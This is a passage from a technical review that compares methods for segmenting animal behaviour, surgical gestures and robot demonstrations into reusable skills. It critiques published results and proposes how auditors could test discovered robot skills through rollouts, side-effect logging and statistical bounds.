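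Two signals that none of the methods had used matched keypoint-MoSeq's boundaries better than those of the other methods. In 50 hours of recordings from mice wearing motion sensors on their heads, sudden changes in acceleration and rotation tended to coincide with keypoint-MoSeq's boundaries, but coincided less, or not at all, with the other methods' boundaries. In about 50 more hours of recordings, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum usually rose as a keypoint-MoSeq syllable began but was flat at the start of the other methods' units.

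As a control in the dopamine test, Weinreb and colleagues repeated the analysis using random moments within each unit instead of its start. This changed the dopamine pattern for keypoint-MoSeq but had little effect for the other methods, so the starting points those methods found were often no more informative than random ones.

Keypoint-MoSeq's lead was smaller against human labels, and Weinreb and colleagues call it modest overall. The clearest difference came from 70 videos of pairs of mice that people had labelled for mounting, investigation and attack. Keypoint-MoSeq had at least one syllable specific to each of these behaviours in every repeat run, while B-SOiD had one in every run only for mounting.

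VAME, another method compared, also did this only for mounting, but it had done better in its developers' own test. For *Identifying behavioral structure from deep variational embeddings of animal motion* (2022), Luxem, Mocellin and colleagues filmed eight mice from below for 25 minutes each. VAME compresses each half-second of movement into 30 numbers, which a network uses to reconstruct that half-second and predict what comes next. A hidden Markov model then groups the compressed half-seconds into motifs. Three experts labelled about six minutes of video with five behaviours, and the researchers compared these labels with 50 motifs from each method.

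If every VAME motif takes the human label it overlaps most, 80.65% of frames get the right label. This measure, called purity, favours methods with many motifs, and one motif per frame would score 100%. Normalised mutual information corrects for this by dividing the information that the two sets of labels share by their average uncertainty. VAME scored only 28.61% on it, partly because 50 motifs were compared with five labels. If five equally common behaviours were each divided evenly among ten motifs, and no motif covered more than one behaviour, the score would be only 58%.

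Sixteen of VAME's motifs matched the experts' labels with more than 90% agreement, compared with five for an autoregressive hidden Markov model, the type of model behind MoSeq. This doesn't contradict Weinreb and colleagues' results, because Luxem and colleagues tested the older kind of model on keypoints, where jitter is a problem. Weinreb and colleagues later confirmed that it performs badly on keypoints. But in both studies the researchers' own method won, and Luxem and colleagues' labels came from one mouse. Weinreb and colleagues say that no single approach is best.

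### Surgical gestures

Surgery researchers have mostly worked in the opposite direction, having people choose the units first. *Robot-assisted surgery* describes an attempt to build a "language of surgery" from small gestures called surgemes, such as pushing a needle through tissue. In JIGSAWS, the standard set of recordings, eight surgeons used a da Vinci surgical robot to practise suturing, tying knots and passing needles on a bench-top model, doing each task five times. The recordings combine video with 30 motion readings a second from the robot's arms and the surgeon's controls, and people labelled every frame from a list of 15 gestures.

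A network then learns to predict the labels. *Multimodal semi-supervised learning for online recognition of multi-granularity surgical workflows* scores the predictions by frame accuracy and by an edit score, which compares the order of the gestures and ignores how long each one lasts. If the real order is reach, push, pull and the network predicts reach, push, reach, push, pull, correcting the five predicted gestures takes two deletions, so the score is 100 × (1 − 2/5) = 60.

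JIGSAWS has two standard ways to choose the test recordings. One holds back a single attempt by each surgeon, so the network has trained on other attempts by the same person. The other holds back every attempt by one surgeon, which tests whether the network can apply what it learned from the other seven to someone new.

Holding back a surgeon for testing doesn't make the situation new, though. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention* notes that the camera never moves and everyone follows the same fixed procedure, so the instruments stay in similar positions. It also mentions a later correction of 12 labelling errors in the suturing recordings, a small share of the labels given 39 recordings of about 20 gestures each. But this kind of correction only fixes clear mistakes, and doesn't settle cases where careful people disagree and neither has made a mistake.

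### Whether a true segmentation exists

One possible objection to all these scores is that there is no correct answer to compare with, because people disagree about where one behaviour ends and the next begins. Luxem and colleagues' three experts all gave the same label to only 71.93% of frames. *DeepAction* reports that two groups of annotators agreed on 78.3% of frames in videos of mice in their home cages and 69.7% in a set of social behaviour videos.

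These figures limit what a score can show. A method that matches one group's labels 85% of the time, when a second group of people matches them 78.3% of the time, may have learned the first group's habits. *DeepAction* explains that accuracy "above human agreement" means only that the method predicts the first group's labels better than the second group does.

*The Mouse Action Recognition System (MARS) software pipeline for automated analysis* compared how eight experienced annotators labelled attack, mounting and close investigation in the same ten videos. They differed over exactly when a behaviour began, when investigation turned into attack, and whether several short bouts were really one long one. Two of them marked much longer bouts than the rest, and the researchers left them out of most of the analysis, so the published disagreement is probably too low. All eight relabelled two of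 the videos at least ten months later. For attack and investigation, their new labels matched their own earlier ones better than they matched other annotators' labels. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from stable differences in how people apply the labels rather than from carelessness.

Agreement was also lower in videos with short bouts, partly because the same boundary shift reduces overlap more in a short segment than in a long one. If two people mark the same 10-frame grasp but one starts and finishes four frames later, their segments share 6 of the 14 frames they cover, or 43%, and fail the 50% test. The same shift on an 80-frame walk leaves an overlap of 76 frames out of 84, or 90%. A low F1 on short skills may therefore mean only that the boundaries are slightly off. To separate missed behaviours from shifted boundaries, a researcher can also report F1 at a lower overlap threshold.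 Ding and colleagues list 10% and 25% as common choices.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the number of units, because the same movement can be correctly divided in more than one way. Weinreb and colleagues ran keypoint-MoSeq on walking flies at several timescales. It found six units per step cycle at the shortest timescale, then two, and eventually one, as the timescale lengthened. With mice, it found one kind of turn in keypoints from an overhead camera but three kinds in three-dimensional keypoints, distinguished by how the mouse held its head.

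Even so, some ways of cutting a recording are better than others for a given purpose, and researchers can test this without a correct answer, for example by checking whether the units are useful. Luxem and colleagues studied four mice with mutations linked to Alzheimer's disease and four normal mice. Human experts who tried to tell the two groups apart were right 46.61% of the time, no better than chance, while VAME found five motifs that the groups used at significantly different rates. *Unbiased quantification of persistent postural and motor deficits following spinal cord injury* found that seven keypoint-MoSeq syllables, including some for turning and grooming, were less common in mice one to six weeks after an injury.

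However, telling groups apart is a fairly easy test of segment boundaries. A method could pass it by detecting that injured mice move slowly, even if its boundaries were in the wrong places. Predicting an independent signal at the moment of a boundary is harder, so the dopamine control is more convincing evidence about boundaries than either group comparison.

For robots, the right test also depends on who will use the skills. Gupta and colleagues' fixed windows were useful for training but had no clear meaning for a person. An auditor needs units that help predict what the robot will do. Even if people agree on the units' names, they may not be able to judge what a skill can do.

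### What carries over to robots

Several of the biologists' checks would work almost unchanged on robot recordings. One is to run the method many times. Keypoint-MoSeq's results vary slightly with its random starting point, so Weinreb and colleagues typically ran it 20 times and calculated the share of runs with a boundary at each moment. If 19 of 20 runs place a boundary after the microwave closes, that boundary is more trustworthy than one that appears in only six. Repetition won't reveal faults in the data, though, because every run uses the same data. Weinreb and colleagues also made artificial recordings with no separate behaviours in them, and keypoint-MoSeq found no distinct syllables there. A method that finds ten skills in such data would probably report ten skills whether or not a recording contained any.

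Robot skills can also be tested on new operators. A researcher can hold back every recording by one person who steered the arm, then check whether the skill codes still match the same chores. The codes should be paired with labels using only the other recordings. *DeepEthogram, a machine learning pipeline for supervised behavior classification from raw pixels* fixed the pairing for B-SOiD before using it to predict human labels in a separate test set.

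Robots also have sensors that could serve the same purpose as the accelerometer. If a method segments recordings using joint angles and camera images, a researcher can withhold the readings from a force sensor in the fingers, then use them to check whether the boundaries coincide with the start and end of contact. This check needs a comparison with random boundaries. In a 194-step kitchen recording, 20 boundaries with a tolerance of two steps either way cover up to 100 steps, so about half of all contact starts and ends could match by chance.

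Other habits would harm an audit. Weinreb and colleagues left out syllables that took up less than 0.5% of the frames, and Luxem and colleagues kept only motifs above 1%. This is sensible for describing typical behaviour, but 0.5% of an hour is 18 seconds, long enough to turn on a burner. Luxem and colleagues also recommend adding new recordings to the training data before dividing them into motifs. A biologist with a finished set of videos can do that, but a robot has to act in situations nobody has recorded yet.

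The deepest difference is that a behavioural unit only has to describe a movement, while a robot skill also has to produce one.

| | Mouse syllable | Surgical gesture | Robot skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses the units | A model, at a timescale people set | People, before labelling starts | A model, using features people chose |
| What carries out the movement | The mouse | The surgeon | A policy that researchers have to train |
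| Result of a misplaced boundary | A misleading description | A misread gesture | Possibly a door left half open or a dropped kettle |

In recordings of rats, keypoint-MoSeq found a syllable specific to pressing a lever. The syllable works as a description because it picks out the right moments, but it specifies only how the rat's pose changes. The model handles the rat's position and heading separately, and its data contain neither the lever nor the force of the press. If the lever had moved, a robot that replayed those poses would miss it, just as a replayed segment misses the microwave handle.

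## Turning segments into skills a robot can run

A group of segments becomes an option once it has a policy, a rule for where to start and a rule for when to stop. The robot also needs a controller to choose among its options. Harvey and colleagues build all of these parts in HiSD, their method for finding skills in images from Minecraft and Craftax, a simpler game seen from above. LOKI, the method in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, builds most of them for the simulated kitchen arm.

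### Cloning the policy

Both methods train their policies by behaviour cloning. HiSD trains a separate network on each skill's segments, while LOKI trains one network on all the segments and adds the skill's number as an input. A shared network can use what it learns about gripping in one skill to perform another, but separate networks are easier to test and delete one at a time.

Cloning also requires a record of the player's action at each step, a kind of supervision that HiSD does not use to find its skills.

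### Learning where a skill may start

The segments show states in which people started a skill, but not states in which the skill can't start. Someone who was moving the kettle might just as well have opened the microwave, yet an ordinary classifier would wrongly treat that state as unsuitable for opening the microwave.

HiSD therefore uses a technique for positive and unlabelled examples, which Elkan and Noto published in 2008. In outline:

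1. Train a classifier to tell recorded starts from all other states. Its output for state *s* is *g*(*s*).
2. Run it on recorded starts held back from training, and call its average output *c*.
3. Estimate the probability that the skill can start in *s* as *g*(*s*)/*c*.

For example, suppose the average output on the held-back starts is 0.2. The skill can start in all of those states, so an output of 0.2 should count as near certainty. A new state with an output of 0.15 then has a probability of 0.15/0.2, or 0.75.

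The division is valid only if the recorded starts are a random sample of all the suitable states, but people don't choose their starts at random. In all three kitchen tasks used to test LOKI, the person opens the microwave first. A start classifier for that skill, trained on those recordings, might accept only states in which the arm is near where it begins the task.

Another approach is to run the finished skill from many states and learn where it succeeds. *LISPR* (2020) trains success predictors to do this, and notes that researchers have paid less attention to initiation sets than to policies and stopping conditions. Klissarov and colleagues warn that success and failure are reliable labels only while the policy stays the same. If the policy is still improving, its early failures still count against states it could now handle, so the initiation set shrinks. A cloned policy that has finished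 training doesn't have this problem.

In either case, the start classifier only controls access to the policy. If a controller skips the check, the policy will still produce actions in any state.

### Learning when to stop

LOKI's stop classifier treats the last state of each segment as an example of stopping and every other state as an example of continuing. A 50-step segment therefore has one example of stopping and 49 of continuing, so a classifier that always predicts continuing is right 98% of the time.

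HiSD's results show how misleading accuracy can be here. In Minecraft, its stop classifiers were 96.5% accurate, but their F1 score was 0.108. Averaged over the skills, fewer than 3% of the endings they marked were correct. Classifiers trained on the true segments had an F1 of 0.088, so bad segment boundaries weren't the main cause. Harvey and colleagues dropped the stop classifiers in Minecraft and let each skill run for up to 64 steps, or about 26 seconds of play. In Craftax, where the whole map is visible, they kept the stop classifiers, which had an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.88 for the start classifiers.

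A stop classifier can end a skill before the subtask is done or let it continue afterwards, and *ReinforceGen* (2025) separates these two mistakes. To reduce early stops, it trains a predictor on whether the whole task succeeded after the skill stopped in a given state. Training this predictor requires a reliable test of task success, which recordings of mixed chores don't include.

A simpler protection is to wait for repeated end signals. The system in *RMBench* (2026) moves to the next subtask only after its classifier has signalled an ending eight times. Suppose a classifier gives a false signal at 1% of steps, independently, during a fifty-step skill. Stopping at the first signal would end the skill early about 40% of the time, while waiting for eight would do so less than once in a million runs. In practice, false signals tend to cluster, for example while the hand blocks the camera,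 so the benefit would be smaller. Waiting also makes every correct stop at least seven steps late.

### Choosing among the skills

HiSD's controller learns from a task reward and can choose a skill or a single action. It cannot choose a skill that the start classifiers mark as unsuitable for the current state. HiSD also builds composite options from skills that often follow one another, such as collecting wood and then making a workbench.

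A composite option takes its start condition from its first skill and its stop condition from its last. In the original options framework, the agent would skip the second skill if the first stopped outside the second's initiation set. As Harvey and colleagues describe composite options, nothing checks whether the second skill may start when the first one ends. An auditor who has tested each skill only in states its classifier accepts could therefore miss some of the states in which the composite runs that skill.

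With LOKI, the robot runs a fixed sequence of skills for each task instead of using a learned controller. A person can read the whole plan in advance, but if, say, the kettle falls over, the robot has no other plan to switch to.

### How well HiSD finds the skills

Harvey and colleagues compared HiSD with CompILE and with OMPN, an older method that learns a hierarchy while imitating actions. All three received the maximum number of skills, *K*, which was the only supervision HiSD needed. CompILE and OMPN also received the recorded actions and the correct order of the subtasks. In addition, CompILE received the number of segments in each recording, and OMPN received the depth of the hierarchy.

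Each task had 500 episodes. A planning program produced the Craftax episodes, and a pretrained game-playing network produced the Minecraft ones, which include wandering and unnecessary actions. The scores below are mean intersection over union, averaged over the two ways of pairing skills with labels. One makes a new pairing for each episode, and the other uses a single pairing for the whole dataset.

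| Task | Skills | HiSD | CompILE | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood and stone, any order | 2 | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Stone Pickaxe Static (fixed order) | 5 | 66% | 45% | 30% |
| Stone Pickaxe Random (varied order) | 5 | 59% | 32% | 27% |
| Mixed goals | 5 | 62% | 56% | 49% |
| Minecraft, grouped labels | 14 | 38% | 6% | 14% |
| Minecraft, all labels | 44 | 31% | 6% | 14% |

Both older methods beat HiSD on the easiest task, but HiSD did best on the other five despite less supervision. Some of its leads are uncertain because each score comes from only five runs. On Stone Pickaxe Static, for example, HiSD's 95% confidence interval (51% to 81%) overlaps CompILE's (27% to 63%).

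The 31% for Minecraft with all 44 labels is the average of 49% with a new pairing for each episode and 12% with one pairing for the whole dataset. The 12% is the relevant figure for reuse, and the other methods scored even lower on it (7% for OMPN and 2% for CompILE).

The Minecraft comparison may also favour HiSD. Harvey and colleagues tuned HiSD's settings with an automated search but chose the other methods' Minecraft settings by hand, because those methods took so much computing power. They also had to turn the game's controls into 2,385 separate actions for the older methods.

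HiSD depends heavily on *K*. In Harvey and colleagues' own test on Stone Pickaxe Static, it scored 0.78 with the correct five skills, 0.47 with six and 0.76 with seven. On the two-skill task, allowing a third skill reduced the score from 0.72 to 0.40. These results are less reassuring than their statement that performance declines gracefully when *K* is too high, though the figures come from single runs, so part of the variation may be chance. Someone with unlabelled kitchen recordings wouldn't know the right number of skills, or have labels to show which choice worked best.

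### Five hundred episodes and five hundred trees

HiSD then compresses the skill sequences with a modified version of Sequitur and represents each episode as a tree of skills and composite skills. Episodes that follow the same plan should produce the same tree. On Stone Pickaxe Static, the true labels produce one tree for all 500 episodes, while HiSD produces 36 different trees and OMPN produces 500. For this analysis, Harvey and colleagues used the run of each method that overlapped most with the true labels.

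On Minecraft with 44 labels, HiSD produces 500 different trees for 500 episodes. The true labels produce 293, so some of this variation is real, but HiSD's trees are also far too large, averaging 283 nodes compared with 23 for the true labels. Sequitur can't allow for mistakes, so one extra segment can create a new tree. An auditor would have to read about 140,000 nodes to cover the whole hierarchy.

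In their conference slides, Harvey and colleagues say that HiSD's tree for Stone Pickaxe Random is structurally identical to the true one. This is true of its best tree, but HiSD produced 47 trees on that task, compared with seven from the true labels.

### What the skills were worth in a new task

To test the skills, Harvey and colleagues trained controllers to make a wooden pickaxe in Craftax, with a reward of 1 for success and nothing before that. An agent that chose single actions failed, and so did plain imitation. The agent with HiSD's skills and composite options nearly reached the maximum reward after about 30,000 steps. An agent with CompILE's skills reached about 0.7.

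This is a fairly easy test of reuse, because making a wooden pickaxe is one stage of the stone pickaxe task in the recordings. The researchers had also removed monsters, hunger and darkness from the game.

They then varied the number of episodes with recorded actions. The table shows the average reward near the end of training for some of the numbers they tried.

| Episodes with actions | HiSD skills only | HiSD skills and composites | True skills and composites |
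|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 90 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 250 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 350 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Agents with composite options needed about 250 episodes to become reliable. With fewer, individual runs tended either to solve the task or to get nothing. Harvey and colleagues blame the cloned policies, whose small errors add up when a composite runs several policies in a row. The failures with the true skills support this explanation.

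The table also weakens the case for the hierarchy. According to the slides, the hierarchy caused the improvement in learning, but with 350 or 500 episodes, the skills alone finished with the same reward. Composite options may still have helped the agent learn faster or more steadily.

In Minecraft, the new task was to collect a log. The agent with HiSD's hierarchy succeeded 50% of the time, while agents with the true skills succeeded every time. The slides describe HiSD as reaching "near-ground-truth reward" in both games, which is fair for Craftax but not for Minecraft.

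### LOKI's kitchen skills

LOKI uses 71 successful kitchen recordings, about 24 for each of three tasks. Every task consists of four chores, starting with the microwave and ending with the hinged cabinet. Each recording has one label, which identifies its task, and nothing marks where the chores begin or end.

LOKI first looks for behaviour that is specific to one task. A network turns each time step into an embedding and compares it with a small codebook whose vectors are tied to the task labels. If *dₖ* is the embedding's distance from vector *k*, the share given to that vector is:

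*p*(*k*) = exp(−*dₖ*²) / Σⱼ exp(−*dⱼ*²)

The entropy of these shares, −Σ *p*(*k*) log *p*(*k*), is low when the embedding is close to a single vector. With three vectors, shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while equal shares have an entropy of 1.10. Low entropy suggests that a chore belongs to one task, and high entropy suggests that several tasks share it. LOKI cuts the recording where the entropy changes sharply.

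This depends on which tasks are in the dataset. LOKI treats moving the kettle as specialised rather than transferable only because the kettle appears in just one of the three chosen tasks. Adding another kettle task could change that, even though the movement would be the same.

LOKI next adds finer cuts where another network's reconstruction error jumps, groups the segments, and removes any of these finer cuts that separate neighbouring segments in the same group. It then finds the most typical sequence of skills for each task and makes every recording of that task follow it. This removes a lot of noise, but it could also hide unusual movements from an auditor. If one person brushed a burner knob on the way to the light switch, LOKI would assign that movement to one of the standard skills, and the policy would still learn from it.

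### Checking LOKI's claims

LOKI's stop classifier has a reported accuracy of 93.7%, where a stop counts as correct if it falls within four steps of the true boundary. The description doesn't make clear whether this is the share of boundaries found or the share of states classified correctly. If it is the share of boundaries, and the errors are independent, the robot would time all four stops correctly in about 77% of attempts. If it is the share of states, the figure could hide many false stops, as accuracy did in Minecraft.

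The stop rule may also have a design problem because β, as written, depends on the state but not on which skill is running. The robot starts moving the kettle in the same state in which it stops opening the microwave, so β could still be high at that point and end the kettle skill immediately. The developers don't describe any protection against this.

A larger problem is that the abstract claims "high success rates" on the kitchen benchmark, while the results include no success rates. They give the average squared error when each method predicts one step ahead on held-out recordings:

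| Method | Average one-step error |
|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning, given the task label | 2.09 |
| LOKI with numbered skills | 6.94 |
| LOKI with continuous skill embeddings | 7.76 |
| OPAL, an older skill discovery method | 10.6 |
| DADS, an older skill discovery method | 12.9 |

LOKI did better than the two older skill methods but had more than three times the error of plain cloning. The developers also write that the continuous version had a lower error than the numbered one, but their table shows the opposite. According to the abstract, the robot solved a "novel, unseen task" by reordering its skills, but the results don't include such a test.

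LOKI's skills may still work, and they might succeed more often than plain cloning, but we can't tell from one-step error. In Gupta and colleagues' kitchen experiments, plain cloning finished all four chores less often than a two-level policy, so a method with good one-step predictions can still do badly over a whole rollout.

Newer work gives further reason to distrust this kind of measure. In *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?*, Li, Blank and colleagues (2026) built a library of 256 short motions from simulated demonstrations and applied it to the output of policies that already worked. Their software replaced each movement a policy proposed with the nearest motion in the library, rotated that motion to face the right way, and adjusted it towards the proposed movement within a limit. Across 13 combinations of policy and benchmark, the average success rate changed by 0.6 percentage points,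 which was within the noise.

Li and colleagues then trained networks to use the library without help from a working policy. Choosing the wrong motion lowered these networks' success by at most 2 points, but placing and adjusting the chosen motion badly lowered it by up to 12. Errors in reproducing recorded movements didn't predict these losses. These errors kept falling as the library grew, even after success stopped improving, and they didn't reflect a drop in success of 4 to 8 points when the library came from a different set of tasks. By analogy, even if LOKI identified every chore correctly, the robot could still miss a handle.

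### Tests of reuse on physical robots

Zhu and colleagues ran BUDS on a physical robot in a long kitchen task, and it succeeded 56% of the time. The skills were learned from the same kind of task, so this tests whether they run on real hardware more than whether they transfer. The evidence for transfer comes from simulation, where the skills also worked for variants of a task that needed different combinations of subtasks. In those tests, learning skills from several tasks together raised success by 8% over learning them separately for each task.

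*SkillPlug* (Ding and Wang, 2026) tested reuse more directly. It learns four or eight skill vectors from recordings of many tasks, then freezes them. A router sets how much each skill contributes. For a new task, the method uses a few demonstrations to train only the router and the final layers that produce actions. On a physical robot, average success on new tasks was 28.5 percentage points higher than without the skills. On three sets of simulated tasks with five demonstrations each, success rose from 42–47% to 80–87%.

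In the simulated comparisons, the policy without skills could adjust only its final layers, so some of SkillPlug's gain may come from having a router to train. SkillPlug's skills are also harder to audit than options because they have no start or stop conditions of their own, and the router blends all of them for each short run of actions. Running one skill by itself therefore shows a blend that the robot may never use.

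People can also design reusable skills by hand. *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on a physical robot of 80.0% for pouring water, 83.3% for inserting a plug and 76.7% for flipping packages. Reusing existing skills cut setup time for new tasks by 40% to 80%. These results show that recombining skills can work well on real hardware, but not that a discovery method would find suitable skills.

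Some of the scores for long tasks are also hard to interpret because they include partial credit. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a physical robot uses a learned progress score to determine when to switch skills. The robot scores 0.6 in the evaluation for completing two stages of a three-stage task, so an average of 0.6 could come from a robot that never finished a task.

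### Stitching demonstrations into tasks nobody showed

*Zero-Shot Generalization from Motion Demonstrations to New Tasks* (Freitag, Combrink and Figueroa, 2026) takes reuse further by breaking each demonstration into small regions of space. Each region has a centre, a spread and the direction the hand was moving in the demonstration. The regions become points in a network called a Gaussian graph, and a standard route-finding algorithm looks for the lowest-weight path from any start to any goal.

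The graph connects one region to another only if they overlap enough and the movement in the first points at least partly towards the second. In the experiments, the cost of a connection was:

cost = distance² / cos(angle)

The angle is between the demonstrated movement and the straight line to the next region. A 10-centimetre step straight ahead has a cost of 100, and the same step 60 degrees off the demonstrated direction has a cost of 200. Two 5-centimetre steps straight ahead have a total cost of only 50, so the route tends to go through closely spaced regions.

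Freitag and colleagues turned these routes into movement in two ways. "Stitching" fits one rule that assigns a velocity to every position, while "chaining" moves through a series of simpler rules. Both are mathematically guaranteed to converge on the goal under the model's assumptions. Stitching works better if something pushes the arm far off course, but chaining can follow more complicated paths, including ones that cross themselves.

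In one simulated test, three demonstrations had a total of six endpoints. Going from each endpoint to every other made 30 tasks, only three of which had been demonstrated. The two versions of chaining reached the goal in 97.5% and 100% of runs, compared with 28.3% and 35.8% for the existing method they built on. On a larger two-dimensional set with 182 tasks, chaining succeeded in 94.1% and 97.4% of runs. Success meant finding a route and reaching the goal within 1,000 simulated seconds.

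They also tested the method on a UR3e, a commercial robot arm, using three demonstrations. The first showed the gripper moving from box A to a transparent cube and closing on it. The second showed it reaching a red cube and closing on that, and the third showed it moving from above the transparent cube to box B. None showed the robot lifting a cube. The robot then carried the red cube to box B, which required all three demonstrations, and took the transparent cube to box A by running the first demonstration backwards. Stitching and chaining each completed both tasks, but Freitag and colleagues don't report the number of attempts.

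People still specified the order of the goals, and the gripper closed when the arm reached the pickup point. The method doesn't adjust if someone moves an object or puts a new obstacle in the way. It also assumes that the demonstrations it reverses are safe to run backwards. The robot approached the cube with an empty gripper but carried the cube on the way back. The graph records only how the gripper moved, and a path with enough room for an empty gripper may not have enough for one carrying a tall glass.

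Connecting demonstrations in a graph makes them reusable, but it also lets the robot attempt movements nobody demonstrated. If ten demonstrations have 20 separate endpoints and the graph connects them all, the robot can attempt 380 start-to-goal movements. An eleventh demonstration with two new endpoints would add 82 more. Freitag and colleagues reasonably present this kind of growth as an advantage, since a factory can add a workstation with one short demonstration. But an auditor who reviewed only the new recording would see one of the 82 movements. In a kitchen, the arm might carry the kettle in one recording and reach across the stove with an empty hand in another. If the two paths overlap, the robot could carry the kettle over a lit burner, even though nobody demonstrated that.

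## Auditing skills by running them

An auditor can't predict everything a robot will do from the recordings behind its skills, because the robot can combine them into movements nobody demonstrated. The auditor has to run the skills. There is no standard way to do this. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, argued that robot learning urgently needed audits, but offered high-level guidance instead of a concrete framework. A reasonable audit would have six steps:

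1. List every skill, including any that training dropped.
2. Run each skill from many starting states.
3. Have several people name each skill without seeing one another's names.
4. Record what happens to objects and how hard the robot presses on them, as well as how it moves.
5. Start each skill in situations where it isn't supposed to start.
6. Run the skills in sequence.

Much of this testing can happen in simulation, where a dropped kettle does no damage. Contact forces still need to be checked on the physical robot, because simulators often get them wrong.

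### Why a continuous code has no list

Numbered skills are easy to list. With a continuous skill code, there is always another code between any two that the auditor has tried.

Suppose the code is a direction on a circle. An auditor could test all 360 whole degrees, but the policy will also run at 41.5 degrees. The untested codes matter because contact can give nearby codes very different effects. A hand that misses the kettle by a millimetre at 41 degrees may catch the handle at 41.5.

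If the robot tips the kettle over only in a range of directions half a degree wide, testing every whole degree has a 50% chance of finding that range, and testing 299 random directions has a 34% chance. Codes with more dimensions are much harder to cover. Trying ten values per dimension means testing 100 codes in two dimensions and 100 million in eight.

The auditor can still estimate how often a random code causes trouble, as long as the test codes come from the distribution the controller will use. The six BUDS policies are numbered, but each also takes a continuous subgoal, so the auditor needs to sample subgoals in the same way.

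### How many clean runs are enough

Before running a skill, the auditor has to define what counts as a failure. It might be any movement of an object that the skill doesn't need to touch, or any contact force above a set limit.

If a skill fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A skill that fails 1% of the time therefore has a 4.95% chance of completing 299 runs without failing. After 299 such runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1% under the conditions sampled.

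| Runs, all without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 299 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. These figures use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method for success rates, but *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) describes tighter alternatives that can need fewer rollouts. The paper also bounds the whole distribution of a policy's performance, since a policy that does well on average can still do very badly in some runs. An auditor should bound the distribution of contact forces too, because a robot whose grip is gentle on average may still occasionally crush a glass.

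The limit applies to one skill at a time. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) covers the related problem of calculating a bound for each of several policies and picking the best. If 20 skills each have a separate 95% bound from their own runs, the chance that all 20 bounds hold could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To be 95% confident that all 20 skills fail less than 1% of the time, the auditor needs 594 runs of each without a failure, or 11,880 in total.

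The runs also have to be independent. If the policy and the simulator involve no randomness, 299 runs from the same starting state will be identical, so they count as only one. Runs with a half-full kettle also provide little evidence about how the skill performs with a full one.

Even a 1% failure rate may be far too high, because a robot that runs 500 skills a day would fail about five times a day.

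### Naming skills separately

People who discuss a skill before naming it tend to settle on one person's idea, so each person should write down a name before the discussion. Suppose four people call skill 7 "move the kettle" and the fifth calls it "clear the stove". The fifth person may have been careless, or may have seen the robot push a pan aside. The auditor can check that person's rollouts to find out which.

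For this to work, people should watch different rollouts. Ten random rollouts have only about a 40% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 5% of them, and having five people watch the same ten doesn't raise that chance. If each person watches a different ten, the chance that at least one of them sees the behaviour is 92%.

The auditor can then test the name by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the skill, along with a picture of a new starting state. If that person can't predict which objects will move, the name isn't good enough.

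### Recording side effects

A video may not show how hard a gripper squeezes, and a success test for the microwave does not cover the glass beside it. The auditor therefore needs a log for each run of every object's position before and after, the highest contact force, and any change in switches or knobs.

Some of those changes would have happened anyway. *SkillSentry* (2026) handles this problem for software agents, whose "skills" are packages of instructions and code. It first works out which actions a skill needs for its advertised purpose. It then runs the agent with and without the skill, both in an ordinary test environment and in one built to bring out behaviour that the skill's files suggest. Comparing the four runs shows what the skill caused.

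An auditor could do the same in a kitchen by running the microwave skill with and without a glass near the door, then repeating both setups with the arm idle. If the glass falls only when the skill runs, the skill caused the fall. If it also falls when the arm is idle, it was too close to the edge.

*SkillSentry* can inspect a skill's instructions to decide what to test, but a neural network policy has no instructions, so the robot's auditor has to guess which situations might cause bad behaviour.

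### Starting skills in the wrong place

A skill's start rule may be wrong, and a controller may skip it. The auditor should therefore switch the rule off and test the policy in states the rule would have rejected. For example, a microwave-opening skill that does nothing when the door is already open is much safer than one that keeps pulling.

Changing only one or two objects at a time keeps the number of tests manageable. Of the 128 possible layouts of the seven kitchen objects, only 29 differ from the usual one in two objects or fewer. With 20 skills, that makes 580 combinations of skill and layout. These would include the closed cabinet that made the microwave policy fail in Armengol Urpí and colleagues' experiment. The auditor would miss any hazard that requires three or more objects to be out of place.

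The starting states should also include states in which other skills end, with the arm still extended or the gripper still holding something. A robot that runs skills in sequence will often start a skill from these states.

### 160,000 sequences

Twenty skills make 20⁴, or 160,000, sequences of length four. If each run took one minute, including time to reset the kitchen, running every sequence once would take 111 days without a break, and running each one 299 times would take 91 years.

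Random sampling provides limited assurance. If 299 random sequences all succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs fail. But 1% of the 160,000 sequences is 1,600, so more than a thousand could still fail every time.

An auditor can do better by covering short combinations of skills. There are 400 ordered pairs, and a sequence of four skills contains three neighbouring pairs, so 134 well-chosen sequences are enough to run every pair. Covering every combination of three takes 4,000 sequences, which would run for about 67 hours.

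Some hazards take three skills to produce. To leave an empty kettle on a lit burner, for example, the robot may have to empty the kettle, put it on the stove and then turn on the burner.

The skills involved may also run far apart in time. A robot could turn on a burner, do ten other chores and then put a towel on the stove, and tests of consecutive skills would miss the danger. An auditor can better catch such cases by listing the conditions that skills can leave behind, such as a lit burner or an open door, and running each of the other skills with each condition already in place. The auditor then doesn't have to try every sequence of skills that could produce a condition.

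### What people learn from watching a policy

All of this relies on people being able to tell from examples what a policy will do. Researchers have studied that ability mainly with agents in games and simulations.

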